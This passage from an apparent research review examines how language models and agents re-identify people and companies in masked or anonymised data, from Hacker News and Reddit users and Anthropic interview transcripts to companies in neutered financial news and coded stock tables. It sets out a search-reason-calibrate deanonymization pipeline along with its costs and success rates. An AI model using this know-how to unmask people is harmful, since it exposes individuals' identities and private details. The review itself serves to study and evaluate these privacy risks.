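2. **Search.** A program converts each profile into a list of numbers, so that similar profiles get similar lists, and picks the closest candidates.
3. **Reason.** A model compares these candidates with the target and either picks one or abstains. In some tests a stronger model then checks the choice.
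4. **Calibrate.** The attack ranks its matches by confidence and keeps only those above a threshold. This replaces the Netflix attack's test of how far the best match stands out.

In the main test, the attack had to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts on the technology forum Hacker News, with about 89,000 candidate accounts. The researchers knew the correct matches because these users had linked to their LinkedIn pages from the forum. Before the test, the researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers.

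They measured recall, the share of people matched correctly, at fixed levels of precision, the share of the attack's answers that are right.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search and reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Search produced good shortlists but was poor at picking the right person from them, so the reasoning stage accounted for most of the gain at 99% precision. At 90% precision, the full attack's recall fell only from 68.3% with 1,000 candidate accounts to 55.2% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that it would be about 45% with a million.

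The 45.1% figure probably overstates the danger to people who try to stay anonymous, because these users had chosen to link their accounts. The 0.1% figure also came from a hard test for the classical method, which was applied to a list of 332 attributes, such as employers and programming languages, instead of film ratings.

A test on Reddit gave a fairer comparison, because the new attack and the classical one started from the same film titles, ratings and dates. The researchers took 9,781 people who discussed films and tried to match each person's posts in the main film forum to their posts in smaller ones. At 99% precision, the new attack matched 2.8% of people and the classical one 0%. Recall depended heavily on the number of clues. At 90% precision, it was 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more. A third test split 5,000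 Reddit users' histories in two, with a year's gap between the halves. The new attack matched about a third of these users at 99% precision, from a pool of 10,000 candidates.

Everyone in these tests had a match among the candidates. Outside a test many people have none, and every answer the attack gives for them is wrong:

precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people who have a match. T is the share of those people whom the attack matches correctly, and W is the share it matches wrongly. F is the share of people without a match for whom the attack still gives an answer. Suppose T is 50% and both W and F are 1%. Precision is 98% if everyone has a match, but only 33% if one person in 100 does. The attack can raise precision by giving only its higher-confidence answers, but this lowers recall. Lermen and colleagues calculate that if only one person in 10,000 had a match,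 their attack could still correctly match 9% of the people who had one, with 90% precision.

They also tested an agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, and let it search the open web with no list of candidates. It correctly named 226 of 338 Hacker News users and got 25 wrong, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. Ko and colleagues gave an agent 40 anonymous search histories from logs that AOL published in 2006. They chose histories in which the same places, jobs or interests kept coming up, and they could confirm the agent's answer for ten.

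### The Anthropic interviews

In most of these experiments, the researchers themselves removed the identifiers. In December 2025, Anthropic published interview transcripts that let researchers test data someone else had masked. An AI interviewer had asked 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, how they used AI at work, and Anthropic had redacted some details.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) found 24 scientists who mentioned published work, then used a model with web search to look for that work. The model reported very high confidence in seven cases, and Li checked these by hand and accepted six. Some of the works it found were theses, which identify the scientist because they have one author, while a paper with several authors only narrows the candidates to its authors. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

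The interviewer had asked the scientists to describe a recent project from first idea to final output, and got more detail through follow-up questions. Many projects may share a method, a research problem or a timeline, but few share all three. Anthropic replied to Li that participants had agreed to the release of their transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". According to Northeastern University's *Anthropic's 'anonymous' interviews cracked by professor with an LLM*, a spokesperson added that the company follows rigorous procedures in research where people expect anonymity.

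Two other teams attacked the same transcripts. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 of them and judged that their agent had named nine people correctly and two wrongly. Ko and colleagues confirmed six identifications. None of the teams had a list of the true identities, so all three counts rest on the researchers' own checks. The counts equal between 5% and 7% of the 125 scientists. The attacks depended on published work that a search could find.

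### Writing style as a clue

In one interview, Ko and colleagues' agent found that a scientist's remarks about research closely matched the wording of a public profile. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested how far writing style alone can identify journalists. Their program measured features such as sentence length, vocabulary and punctuation, and GPT-4.1 used these measurements to compare articles.

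When the attacker suspected a particular journalist and had 500 of that person's articles, the method achieved an F1 score of 0.827 (F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1). With ten articles, the score was 0.674. Without a suspect, the method's first guess was right for only 7.8% of articles.

Much of the difficulty was in finding candidates. Web search put the true author on a list of 20 for only 1.2% of articles, compared with 78.1% for a prepared database of journalists. Even when the true author was on the list, the method picked the right name only 12.5% of the time. In these tests, style was more useful for checking a suspicion than for finding an unknown author.

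### Attackers and blinded analysts

An attacker sets out to find a name, while a blinded reader has a different task. Ko and colleagues tested how much this difference matters by giving models two invented tables of ten records each, with exactly one person in both. In one version, the user asked an ordinary question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. In another, the user asked the model to find anyone who appeared in both tables.

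| Model | Linked the person during ordinary analysis | Linked the person when asked to |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13% | 85% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 48% |
| Claude 4.5 | 77% | 92% |

A probe that asks for the name would therefore greatly overstate how often GPT-5 identifies people unprompted, but would give a much closer estimate for Claude 4.5. These rates may be higher than those of a blinded analyst, because every question required the model to use both tables, which made matching people close to the task itself. A reader with a single masked table has less reason to look for a name. An instruction to protect privacy cut the rates during ordinary analysis to between 0% and 7%, but the models also completed 5 to 10 percentage points less of their assigned work.

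An attacker can also collect documents, list candidates and run the attack several times. A language model reading masked data without search can draw only on what it learned in training, which helps most with well-known targets. The risk in blinding therefore differs from the risk in privacy. Identifying an obscure patient is a serious breach of privacy, but it hardly affects the model's analysis if the model learned nothing else about that patient. The companies that are hardest to hide are also the ones a model has learned the most about.

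Like an attacker, a language model reading masked reports can accumulate clues when a consistent code links a company's reports, but it doesn't need to be as sure of the company's identity. Attackers abstain when they are unsure because a wrong name is useless to them. A model that has narrowed a report to four or five companies can still be influenced by what it learned about them in training. If all of them were banks that collapsed in 2008, the model could infer the outcome without identifying the bank, just as anyone could learn the diagnosis of the two women in Sweeney's table. Hiding a company among similar ones therefore conceals what happened next only if their outcomes differed.

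## Identifying companies and dates in masked text

Glasserman and Lin's program compared phrases in each headline with the company's official name and replaced only close matches. They had also tried spaCy, a software library that tags names in text, but it often missed companies and cut out important words. Some newer studies use a language model to find what needs masking. *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026), a study of stock analysts' reports, uses a model to mark the company's name and ticker and all mentions of the analyst's target price, then replaces these with placeholders. It keeps the analyst's other forecasts and reasoning, which may still be enough to identify the company.

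### Entity neutering

Engelberg, Manela, Mullins and Vulicevic (2025) built a check for such leftovers into the mask itself. Their method, *entity neutering*, keeps changing a text until a language model fails to recognise the company. An abstract that Universidad de Chile posted for a talk by Mullins describes the steps:

1. **Mask.** A language model replaces the terms that relate to the company.
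2. **Paraphrase.** The model rewrites the text.
3. **Test.** An independent model tries to name the company.
4. **Repeat.** If the independent model succeeds, the text goes back to the first step. If it fails, the text is finished.

In the Tarnwick report, the first round might replace the name, the city and the date. If the tester still recognised the dairy from its oat yoghurt recall, the next round might replace the mention of the recall with "a product problem".

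Engelberg and colleagues tested the method on more than 500,000 financial news articles. After neutering, ChatGPT and other models identified the right company no more often than random guessing would. For the articles that the models did not identify, the sentiment a model found in the neutered text matched that of the original more than 90% of the time. An earlier abstract on Manela's website reports a weaker result. Models could recognise neither the company nor the period in about 90% of one million articles, so about 100,000 still contained a usable clue to one or the other.

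The result depends on how many times the tester tries. Suppose a tester names the company in 30% of its attempts at a text. The text has a 70% chance of passing one test, but an equally capable reader would still have a 30% chance of recognising the company. The text would pass five independent tests only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). Engelberg and colleagues checked their finished articles with several models, which guards against a text passing by chance, but only for readers about as capable as those models.

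### Earnings calls

Lopez-Lira and colleagues applied entity neutering to several kinds of financial text and asked GPT-4o to name the company. The longest texts were chief executives' opening statements from earnings calls, in which a company's executives discuss its results with investors.

| Masked text | Largest companies identified | Smallest companies identified |
|---|---|---|
| Opening statement of an earnings call | 65.8% | 30.9% |
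| One month's headlines, at least ten | 55.6% | 8.8% |
| One headline | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| One sentence on what the headline means for the company | 6.2% | 0.03% |

The table compares the largest and smallest thirds of companies for earnings calls, and the largest and smallest tenths in the other rows. GPT-4o identified 40.8% of earnings calls by companies in the middle third.

GPT-4o correctly named the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and in 85% to 94% of calls by Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia and Tesla. Guessing famous companies cannot explain these rates. Each company holds about four of these calls a year, so none could account for more than about 75 of the 593 calls in the large group, and always giving the same name would have been right at most 13% of the time.

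One of the calls came from Ethan Allen, an American furniture maker. The researchers had masked the names, numbers, places and dates, but GPT-4o still identified the company, quarter and year. The remaining text was more specific than generic business language, which is how Lopez-Lira and colleagues describe it. The chief executive spoke of wholesale orders, a retail division and "design centers", a combination that few companies share. He also said a change in the tax laws had raised earnings, which fits the months after the US tax reform of December 2017.

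These results probably come from a weaker version of the method, which would explain why they seem to contradict the chance-level result for news articles. The full procedure rewrites a text until the tester can no longer name the company. With a tester as capable as GPT-4o, it would have kept rewriting Apple's calls until GPT-4o could no longer recognise Apple. An identification rate of 100% means that the masking stopped too early or that the tester was much weaker than GPT-4o. The Ethan Allen text also reads like a transcript with words cut out rather than a paraphrase. The experiment therefore shows that masking the names and numbers in a long text is not enough to prevent identification, but it is weak evidence about texts that have passed a demanding test.

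All of these calls took place before GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff, so they cannot show whether the model remembered them or worked out the companies from clues. The headlines can be used to compare these two explanations.

### Headlines, in bundles and alone

After neutering, routine headlines about earnings or executives' share sales look almost the same for every company. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore grouped each company's headlines by month and kept the groups with at least ten headlines. GPT-4o identified the company in 21.1% of the 8,714 groups from before its cutoff, and in 70% of the groups for the seven large technology companies in the earnings-call test.

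These scores also reflect real identification. The top tenth of companies had 637 bundles over at most 294 months, with no more than one bundle per company each month. Always naming the same company would therefore have scored at most 46%, while GPT-4o scored 55.6%.

The rate was 28.0% for bundles from the 21 months before the cutoff and 28.6% for the 133 bundles after it. GPT-4o must have identified companies in the later bundles from general knowledge of what they sell and how they operate. The comparison is rough, because the margin of error on 133 bundles is about eight percentage points and the later bundles may cover better-known companies. Still, the results give no sign that the model needed to have seen the news before.

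When given a single masked headline about one of the largest companies, GPT-4o correctly identified the company 7.5% of the time. Always naming the most-covered company would have been right 7.0% of the time, so the text might have given the model almost no help.

GPT-4o occasionally identified a company from a single masked headline, rather than always naming the most-covered company. It was right for 0.6% of headlines about the smallest tenth of companies, where always naming the most-covered company would score zero and guessing at random from the list of 501 companies would score 0.2%. Across all ten size groups, the published figures give an accuracy of about 2.2% for GPT-4o and 0.7% for always naming the most-covered company.

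Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy on single headlines from after its cutoff was close to or below random choice, and concluded that the model showed little recall there. But the random-choice baseline had changed more than the model's accuracy. The later sample contained only 14 of the largest companies, compared with 71 before, which raised the score for random choice from 1.4% to 7.1%. GPT-4o did not have the list of 14, so it could not benefit from having fewer options. Its accuracy fell from 7.5% to 6.9% for the largest companies and from about 2.2% to 1.8% across all sizes. As with the bundles, the model retained most of its accuracy after the cutoff.

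### Reducing a headline to its economic logic

The researchers next tried a much stronger mask. GPT-4o read each original headline and described in one sentence how the news might affect the company, without specifics. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, then masked any remaining details. A headline about Amazon launching the Kindle in Mexico became a statement that the firm could earn more by reaching new customers in an unnamed location.

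This roughly halved identification across the ten size groups, from 2.2% to 1.1%. Most of the drop came from small companies, whose identification rate fell almost to zero. For the largest tenth of companies, the rate fell only from 7.5% to 6.2%, which is below the 7.0% achieved by always naming the most-covered company.

In a separate test on the seven technology companies, GPT-4o recognised the company from 46.3% of Apple's statements, 27.5% of Tesla's, 21.6% of Microsoft's, 19.2% of Amazon's, 11.9% of Meta's, 3.3% of Alphabet's and 0.6% of Nvidia's. The Apple figure would be little evidence of recognition if GPT-4o also answered "Apple" for nearly half of the other companies' statements.

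If the model's answers did not depend on the text, it would answer "Apple" equally often for every company's statements, and likewise for the other names, so the seven rates would add up to no more than 100%. They add up to 130%, so the statements must still contain some information about the company. For statements from after the cutoff, the total is 136%, which again points to clues and not to memory of the news. The rates for the five industry groups add up to 122%, so the model's guesses about them also contain a little information, even though they scored poorly against a constant answer.

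One possible source of these clues is how the researchers produced the sentences. GPT-4o saw the company's name when it wrote them, so its knowledge of the company could have influenced which effects it mentioned. A model that writes the summary from only a masked headline would avoid this problem.

The sentences kept little information useful for forecasting. When GPT-4o used them to predict whether a share would rise or fall that day, it was right 51% to 58% of the time when it gave an answer. If "unknown" counts as wrong, it was right less than half the time for all seven companies.

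### Dates

Removing only the date from a text does little to hide when it was written. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o to date each day's front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal*, about nine a day, with the names left in. For days before its cutoff, the model got the year right 98.5% of the time, the month and year 90.4%, and the exact day 47.0%. For later days, the figures were 28.8%, 20.7% and 7.9%.

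Dating masked text, unlike identifying companies, depends heavily on training. A model can identify a phone maker in next year's news because the company will still sell phones, but to date an election or a bankruptcy it needs information about when the event happened. The prompt for the later headlines included a statement that GPT-4o's training data ran to the end of 2025, but this did not help the model supply the missing information.

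Entity neutering hides dates much better. Given company headlines bundled by month, GPT-4o got the month and year right for 76.7% of unmasked bundles from before its cutoff. After neutering, it got even the year right for only 19.7%.

GPT-4o got the year right for 50.5% of masked bundles from the last 21 months before the cutoff. Lopez-Lira and colleagues treat this as a sign that recent dates are easier to recover, but always answering "2022" would have scored 57% if the bundles were spread evenly over the period, which covers only 2022 and part of 2023. GPT-4o does seem to favour recent years, since its guesses for the earlier bundles were on average about three years too late.

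GPT-4o showed a similar habit with the one-sentence statements. It gave the right year for 3.5% to 12.2% of statements from before the cutoff, depending on the technology company, and for 21% to 34% of those from after it. Memory cannot explain the higher scores, because the model had never seen the later news. The later statements came from October 2023 to June 2024, so always answering "2023" would have been right about a third of the time.

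Earnings calls again revealed more. GPT-4o got the year right for 44.7% of calls by large companies and 33.3% of calls by small ones. It got the year right for 95.9% of Apple's calls, and both the quarter and the year for 93.2%.

For Meta, GPT-4o got the year right for 73.5% of calls but the quarter and year for only 2.0%. Choosing the quarter at random would have produced about 18%, so a difference in labels probably explains the low score. Meta discusses the last quarter of a year in a call early the next year. If GPT-4o named the quarter under discussion and the researchers' data used the date of the call, a model that identified every call perfectly would score about 75% on the year and 0% on the quarter. Apple's financial year starts around October, so it discusses its first financial quarter in a call in the first calendar quarter, and the two labels agree. GPT-4o may therefore have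 dated the calls of companies like Meta very accurately despite the low quarter scores.

### Newer models and a choice of four companies

GPT-4o dates from 2024. In November 2026, *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on news about the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. These were *decision models*, language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text.

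Each record contained up to six news items, along with the company's sector, size group and recent performance. The researchers removed the names of companies and people, tickers, dates, share prices and price moves. They also replaced background figures with words such as "moderate". But they kept reported earnings, revenue and company forecasts, because those figures were the news. A separate program then searched for anything they had missed. Fewer than 0.5% of records still contained a name, ticker or date.

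In the identification test, each model saw 400 masked records from July to September 2025 and chose among four companies. All four came from the same sector and size group and had similar amounts of news.

| Model | Right company chosen |
|---|---|
| d1-ultra, the best commercial model | 74% |
| mercury-decide, the weakest commercial model | 62% |
| Laya, an open model | 32% |
| Guess based only on how much news each company had | 28% |

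The other two commercial models used in the trading tests, span-02 and drex-v2.0, scored 66% and 68%. Laya's score has a 95% interval of about 28% to 37%, so Laya may have done no better than the guess.

The baseline is higher than 25% because the companies were imperfectly matched on news activity. In an earlier version of the test, the researchers drew the three wrong companies at random. A guess based only on news activity then scored 36%, because the right company always had news and the others often had little. Without the matching, Laya's 32% would have looked worse than a simple guess, and the commercial models' lead would have looked smaller.

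Dehkordi and colleagues had planned to exclude any model that scored above 40%, but all six commercial finalists exceeded that limit. The researchers warned that "masking hides names, not companies". They kept three of the six for comparison and recorded this change before they saw the final test results.

d1-ultra could score 74% with the list even if it would name the company much less often without it. Suppose 20 companies share a sector and size group, and the news fits five of them equally well. A model that works this out but knows nothing more would name the right company 20% of the time. If it instead chose from a list of the right company and three drawn at random from the other 19, it would score 72%. There is a 47% chance that none of the three wrong companies fits the news, which leaves only the right answer, and otherwise the model can guess among the companies that fit. The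 commercial models' results therefore show that the models can use masked news to rule out many companies, but not that they settle on one name as they read.

### Whether the names made a difference

Dehkordi and colleagues also put the names back in 5,923 records from January to July 2026 and compared d1-ultra's predictions on the masked and unmasked versions. For each day, they calculated the rank correlation between the model's ranking of the companies and the ranking of their share-price moves, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The average was 0.026 with masked records and 0.029 with unmasked ones, so the names made almost no difference.

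This is good evidence that the visible name added little, but weaker evidence that the model did not use outside knowledge. If d1-ultra could recognise many of the companies through the mask, it could use outside knowledge about them in both versions. The comparison would be more informative for a model that could not recognise the masked companies.

The researchers give two other reasons to doubt that recognition produced the commercial models' results. The models' predictions correlated with price moves between one day's close and the next day's opening, but not with moves after the opening. Laya showed the same pattern although it barely recognised the companies. But its correlation with the overnight moves was only about half as large, at 0.037 compared with 0.074 to 0.077 for the commercial models. Recognition is evidently not necessary for the pattern, but recognition or better reading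 could explain some of the difference in strength.

The commercial models also did worse in 2026 than in the last quarter of 2025, which seems unlikely if they had memorized what happened in 2026. Better coverage of 2025 in their training data probably doesn't explain the drop, because a language model with a cutoff of April 2024, before both periods, also did worse in 2026.

The companies behind the commercial models have not disclosed their training data, and they released the models in October 2026, after the period under study. Dehkordi and colleagues therefore planned a further test on at least three months of news from 22 October 2026 onwards, but had not yet run it when they published. The test will compare the models' predictions and identification rates with the earlier ones. If the models recognise companies in the new articles just as often, they must be relying on clues, as GPT-4o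 apparently did with headlines.

### Why the rates range from chance to 100%

The amount of text has the largest effect on how often a model identifies a company. GPT-4o identified 30.9% of small companies from an opening statement but only 7.5% of the largest companies from a headline, so a long text about an obscure firm can reveal more than a short one about a famous firm. Several headlines together can also identify a company, even when each one alone rarely would. If each headline about a large company had an independent 7.5% chance of revealing its name, ten headlines would reveal it at least once 54% of the time (1 − 0.925¹⁰). GPT-4o's actual rate for bundles of ten or more was 55.6%, though the close match is partly luck because the two tests grouped companies by size differently.

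A company's fame matters most when the text is short. Models identified the largest companies about twice as often as the smallest from earnings calls, but about thirteen times as often from single headlines. Averages can hide this difference. GPT-4o identified the company in only 2.2% of single headlines overall, but its rate was much higher for the largest companies. The chance-level result for 500,000 neutered articles could also hide a small group of companies that models still recognise.

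Results also depend on the model. Laya and d1-ultra read the same masked records and scored 32% and 74%, so GPT-4o's results are likely to understate what the leading models of late 2026 can identify. Neutered text may also become less safe over time, because the loop stops when a particular tester fails to identify the company, and a later model with more knowledge may recognise it from clues the tester missed. Researchers who reuse neutered articles with a newer reader would need to repeat the identification test with a model at least as capable as that reader, and send any articles it identifies back through the loop.

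## Identifying stocks, datasets and subjects from masked numbers

Models can often identify a company from the products, deals and troubles mentioned in a news report. A table of share prices has none of these clues, so once researchers replace the company's name with a code, a model has only the numbers and any labels the researchers leave beside them.

### Chinese shares under codes

*From Knowing to Doing*, published in May 2026, describes KTD-FIN, a benchmark in which models trade shares from the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies. The models receive prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them, but no news or company accounts. The benchmark has four levels of masking.

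| Level | Stock | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Real ticker | Real date |
| Stock-blind | Code, such as asset_0006 | Real date |
| Date-blind | Real ticker | Day number, such as day_+12 |
| Blinded | Code | Day number |

The codes stay the same within a run, but the researchers reshuffle them between runs, so identifying asset_0006 in one run does not help in the next.

The mask also has to cover the tools that models use to look up data, such as one that ranks stocks by recent returns. Otherwise, a single lookup could reveal a stock's name. When a model requests data on asset_0006, a program translates the code into the real ticker, fetches the data, and restores the code and day numbers before returning the result.

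The numbers themselves stay as they are. The paper describes no rescaling of prices, and a price above 1,000 yuan would fit very few Chinese shares. The researchers also left visible the board, or section of the stock market, where each stock trades. The board determines how far a share's price may move in a day, which is 10% on the main board and 20% on the ChiNext and STAR boards.

### Ten models try to name the stock

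The researchers tested the mask by showing ten models what a trading model would see for 200 combinations of stock and date. For each one, the models had to list five possible tickers and guess the date.

| Correct answer | Best model | Average of the ten | Published random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ticker listed | 3.0% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Any of the five tickers | 10.2% | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| Date within seven trading days | 16.0% | 7.2% | 1.9% |
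| Any of the five tickers and the date | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, included the right stock in its five guesses 10.2% of the time, about seven times the published random baseline of 1.4%. *From Knowing to Doing* still concludes that the mask works, because the best results for five tickers and for stock and date together are within "a small additive margin of the random baseline". The 1.4% baseline implies a pool of about 350 stocks, although the index has 300, perhaps because its membership changed over the period. A pool of 300 would give a baseline of 1.7%. With either pool, random guessing would be right about three times in 200, compared with about 20 for Claude Opus 4.7.

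The visible board could explain the difference. The data also included the label "csi300", so a model could restrict its guesses to index members on the right board. Suppose the researchers were equally likely to pick any of the index's 300 stocks, and that these trade on four boards. A board with n members then has an n/300 chance of containing the chosen stock, and five guesses from that board have a 5/n chance of including it. Each board therefore adds 5/300 to the score, whatever its size, and the total is 4 × 5/300, or 6.7%. For a single guess it is 1.3%. The models' averages were very close to these figures, at 7.0% and 1.4%, so the models may have learned almost nothing about the stock from its prices.

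The board cannot explain the results for dates. The dates came from five periods. If each lasted about 43 trading days, like the benchmark's short trading tests, a model that always named the middle of one period would score 7% (1/5 × 15/43). GLM-5.1 scored 16.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 14.7%, about twice that. The models may have recognised market-wide movements. The CSI 300 rose 24.3% between 9 September and 15 November 2024, and few other periods would look similar.

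The low joint score of 1.5% does not show this weakness, because it counts a date only when the model also identified the stock. A model can profit from the date alone. If it recognised the start of the 2024 rise and remembered that prices kept climbing, it could buy almost any share and expect a gain.

### How the codes changed trading

The researchers tested one model, Step-3.5-Flash, at all four levels of masking. With real tickers, it justified buying Kweichow Moutai by calling it a "liquor leader", although the data contained no description of any business. When codes replaced the tickers and day numbers replaced the dates, it mentioned only measures such as returns, volatility and losses. When only the dates were hidden, it still described the companies. When only the tickers were hidden, it instead made vague remarks, for example that a stock's valuation was reasonable, though it had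 no company accounts to support them.

*From Knowing to Doing* also reports that a model refused to trade in 25 of 25 tests when it received the same numbers without the tickers, but this doesn't fit the detailed results. Under full masking, Step-3.5-Flash traded when it had data, with a median loss of 1.83% when it could use the lookup tools and 3.76% when it received a fixed list of stocks. It stayed out of the market only when the prompt contained codes and no price data. Refusing was sensible in that case, because a code such as asset_0042 gives no information about whether to buy. The result with real tickers and no data is better evidence of memory, because Step-3.5-Flash traded, losing 0.16%, with only its training to base the trades on.

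Three other models refused to trade less often when the data were masked. Masking tickers and dates cut Claude Opus 4.7's refusal rate from 20% to 2% and more than tripled how much it traded. Masking lowered the median return of each of the three models by 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points, but raised Step-3.5-Flash's by 0.3 points when that model had the tools. These differences are small and come from trading periods of about two months.

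### BlindTrade and memory of past returns

*Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) describes BlindTrade, a system that trades American shares labelled with codes. It turns the ticker AAPL into STOCK_0026 and replaces names such as "iPhone" and "Tim Cook" in headlines. Four copies of a language model, each with a different role, then score the stocks from the masked headlines and from measures of price trends and risk. Between January and August 2025, the system returned 32%, compared with 8.5% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

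Jeon and Lee acknowledge that they did not test the mask directly by running the system with real tickers for comparison. They did shuffle the system's final scores among the stocks, and the correlation between scores and later returns fell from an already low 0.015 to 0.0004. This shows that the scores contained information about particular stocks. But the correlation would also have fallen if the language model had identified the stocks and recalled their returns, so the test cannot distinguish analysis from memory.

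In a longer test, BlindTrade did worse than the index fund in 2024 and better in 2025. A system that relied on memory should have done better in 2024, which is more likely to be in the model's training data. This is only weak evidence that BlindTrade did not rely on memory, because market conditions also change from one period to the next. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026), a review of how researchers test trading models, makes this point.

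Remembering past returns could be very useful to a model that identified the stock and the date. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The model's guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after its knowledge cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval that included zero.

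Wang's benchmark masks prices as well as names and dates. It sets every stock's starting price to 100 and rescales per-share dollar amounts in the headlines by the same factor, so a price target 10% above the share price stays 10% above it. The prompt gives each stock's sector, which narrows the possibilities considerably, because the benchmark has only 56 stocks in 11 sectors.

### One table in four formats

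Researchers often test models on well-known public datasets, such as the Titanic passenger list or the Iris table of flower measurements. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised several of these tables. To see whether this inflated test results, they showed the models 20 labelled rows and asked for the label of another row, for example whether a passenger survived. They repeated the test with the tables in four formats. The last three columns give GPT-4's accuracy.

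| Format | What changes | Titanic | Five memorised tables, average | Four tables with no sign of memorisation, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing, and the prompt names the dataset | 96% | 89% | 69% |
| Perturbed | Numbers shift by about 1%, names and IDs change, and the prompt still names the dataset | 82% | 85% | 70% |
| Renamed | Columns and categories also get new wording, numbers are rounded, and the prompt omits the dataset's name | 80% | 83% | 70% |
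| Standardised | Columns become X1 to Xn, categories become numbers, and every numerical column has mean 0 and the same spread | 65% | 74% | 55% |

Small changes to the values reduced accuracy only on the memorised tables. Most of that drop came from the Titanic table, probably because GPT-4 could no longer use the passengers' names to recall who survived. In the perturbed format, the prompt still included the dataset's name, so the mask hid individual passengers but not the table's source.

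Standardising the tables also reduced accuracy on the unfamiliar ones, by about 15 points. GPT-4 had not memorised rows from these tables, so the drop came from losing the meaning of the columns, which it needed to apply general knowledge such as the link between education and income. The drop is therefore weak evidence of whether the mask hides the dataset. Bordt and colleagues did not ask the models to name the standardised tables, so the accuracy figures do not give an identification rate.

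### Tables newer than the models

Qiu, Du and colleagues, in *From Prompts to Trees*, ran a similar test in October 2026 with four models and six newer datasets. In the masked version, a column such as "Age" became "Feature 2", and the labels "yes" and "no" became "Class 1" and "Class 0". Accuracy fell in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the average drop across all 24 was 20.14 percentage points.

Four of the datasets could not have been in the models' training data. Two came out in July 2025, after the newest of the four models, and the other two contained artificial records that a data-science competition site generated in 2025. Masking reduced accuracy by an average of 19.3 points on these four datasets and 21.7 points on the two older ones, so memorized rows explain little of the drop.

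Much of the fall in accuracy probably came from the masked labels. Unlike Bordt and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues gave the models no labelled examples, so a model had no way to tell which condition "Class 0" stood for. On a table of brain tumours with two possible grades, the accuracy of three of the models fell from 85–89% to 33–35%, well below chance. Swapping the two labels in their answers would have made them right about two-thirds of the time. Such a fall measures how much the mask confused a model, but the model might still recognise the dataset.

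### Renamed puzzles and equations

Researchers in automated planning can sometimes see directly whether a model recognises a masked problem, because the model writes out its reasoning. In Blocksworld, a standard problem, a robot arm stacks blocks and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Mystery Blocksworld, the masked version, keeps the rules but changes the words. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) replaces "on" with "pred7" and "stack" with "act3". *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses twenty sets of new names, including random strings and unrelated words, such as "attack", "succumb", "overcome" and "feast" for the four actions.

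In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested this kind of masking on eight planning problems, with 45 new tasks for each. They replaced every name with a random string and read the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never the other four. In Sokoban, for example, it recognised from the rules alone that a player pushes boxes around a grid.

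Recognition made little difference to the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 104 tasks with the normal names and 97 with random strings on the four problems it recognised, and 141 and 134 on the other four. It solved seven fewer tasks with random strings in each group, so it could evidently solve masked problems without knowing what they were. But a model can recognise a problem without mentioning it, so it may have recognised more than four.

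*PhysGym* (2025) applies the same idea to physics. Models run simulated experiments to find the underlying equation, with one of four levels of prior knowledge. At the highest level, they get a description of the problem and variables with familiar names, such as m for mass. At the lowest, they get no description, and the variables are called var_1 and var_2. Researchers can compare the levels to measure how much a model relies on prior knowledge, but they could not tell from a lower score without the names whether the model had recognised the law.

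A formula can also fit more than one subject. Suppose a model finds that var_4 equals a constant times var_1 times var_2, divided by the square of var_3. This could be the gravitational force between two masses or the electric force between two charges. If the constant is 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹, the value of the gravitational constant in standard units, the model can identify the force as gravity.

### Numbers that act as fingerprints

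Exact values are the easiest clues for a model that has memorised the source. Bordt and colleagues gave GPT-4 the level of the NASDAQ share index on 20 consecutive days and asked for the next day's level. The average error was 0.07% for 2020 but 1.30% for 2022, which was after the model's training data ended. Repeating the previous day's level would have given an error of 1.20% in 2022. The prompt named the index and the year, so the model apparently matched the 20 levels to a series it had memorised.

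GPT-4 correctly filled in a three-decimal family-history score for 243 of 250 patients in a well-known diabetes dataset, based on each patient's other values. But it got none of 250 right when the missing value was a statistical weight in Adult Income, a well-known table of census records. GPT-4 could recite that table's first rows but showed no sign of having memorised the rest. Using the opening rows of a public table is therefore riskier than drawing rows at random.

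*Profit Mirage* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3 with 2,000 questions about financial markets and found significant memorisation. Some of the questions named a company and asked for its closing price on a given date. A blinded model would have to do the reverse and identify the company from the price, which it may not be able to do even if it can recall the price when given the name and date.

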